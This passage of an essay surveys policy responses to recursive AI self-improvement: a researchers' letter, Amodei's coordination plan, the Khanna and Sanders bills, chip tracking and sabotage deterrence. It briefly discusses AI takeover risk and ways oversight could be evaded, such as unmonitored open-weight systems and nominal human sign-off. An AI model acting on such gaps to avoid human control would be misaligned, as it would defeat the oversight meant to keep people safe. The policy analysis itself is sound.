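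The letter is not binding, and its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. It also quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is strong evidence against relying on the leading researchers' ability, because many of them thought they needed outside help to slow down.

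Tim Fist and Saif Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, break the letter's case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They take the claims seriously but think slowing AI could also delay large benefits, such as new medicines, so they favour preparations that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Their reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's case for a safeguard that takes little effort, but they apply it to government.

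Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a three-step proposal Amodei made in September to widen coordination. First, outside evaluators would get the same access to laboratories as employees. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits. Finally, the coordination would extend to other countries, including authoritarian ones. Altman promised that OpenAI would take the first step too. The evaluators could supply the figures needed to detect growth across several laboratories, but only if they were allowed to combine what they learned.

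### Proposals for a ban

Two proposals in Congress would go much further. Representative Ro Khanna announced in September that he would introduce a bill, which *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) calls the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Common Dreams, until the government has safeguards in place, the bill would ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input. A new agency would have independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Developers could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logs or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system.

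The planned ban comes closest to Yudkowsky's proposal because it applies to self-improvement itself, not to how capable a system has become. But the auditors would cover only frontier laboratories, so a small project might break the law without anyone noticing.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would apply to any "person or entity", so it would cover small projects and open-weight developers. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

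The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

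A ban based on ability has the same weakness as a trigger based on ability, because a takeoff could begin before the system met the bill's definition of superintelligence. The pause would help with the most advanced systems. In a statement published in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. A primitive self-improving program might still go unnoticed until it was no longer primitive.

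The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

METR's report on Anthropic made the debate more urgent that autumn. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano responded by calling for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He thought AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months.

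Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee giving a personal view, argues that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to bad policy. Developers have long used AI to improve AI, and the post objects to treating the practice as a disease. It still supports worldwide laws to keep people in practical control of AI development. The post's warning is fair when applied to legal definitions. A law against any software that helps to improve AI would cover ordinary programming tools, while developers might easily satisfy a law against improvement "without human input" by having someone click a button. A limit on unreviewed changes would be narrower than the first law and harder to evade than the second, if it also specified what counts as a review.

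### Projects that nobody can inspect

All of these rules are hard to apply to open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, build a self-improving system around it and leave out the counter. The original developer cannot recall the copies. Yudkowsky's persuasion might still reach some of these users, but an auditor inside the original laboratory would learn nothing about them.

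Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states control advanced AI chips much as they control uranium, by tracking them, stopping smuggling and using features that report a chip's location. Such controls could reveal a large secret project, though probably not a small one running on ordinary rented computers. A cloud company could add its own limits on unexplained growth in computing use, which would work even if the customer didn't know about takeoff safeguards.

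They expect the threat of sabotage to deter rival states. A country that made a dangerous bid for superintelligence could face cyberattacks on its training runs or physical attacks on its data centres. Sabotage would not require the reckless project to cooperate, but rivals would have to discover the project in time, and they too would be uncertain where the critical threshold lies. They might wait for proof and act too late, or act on suspicion and attack a project that was still far below the threshold.
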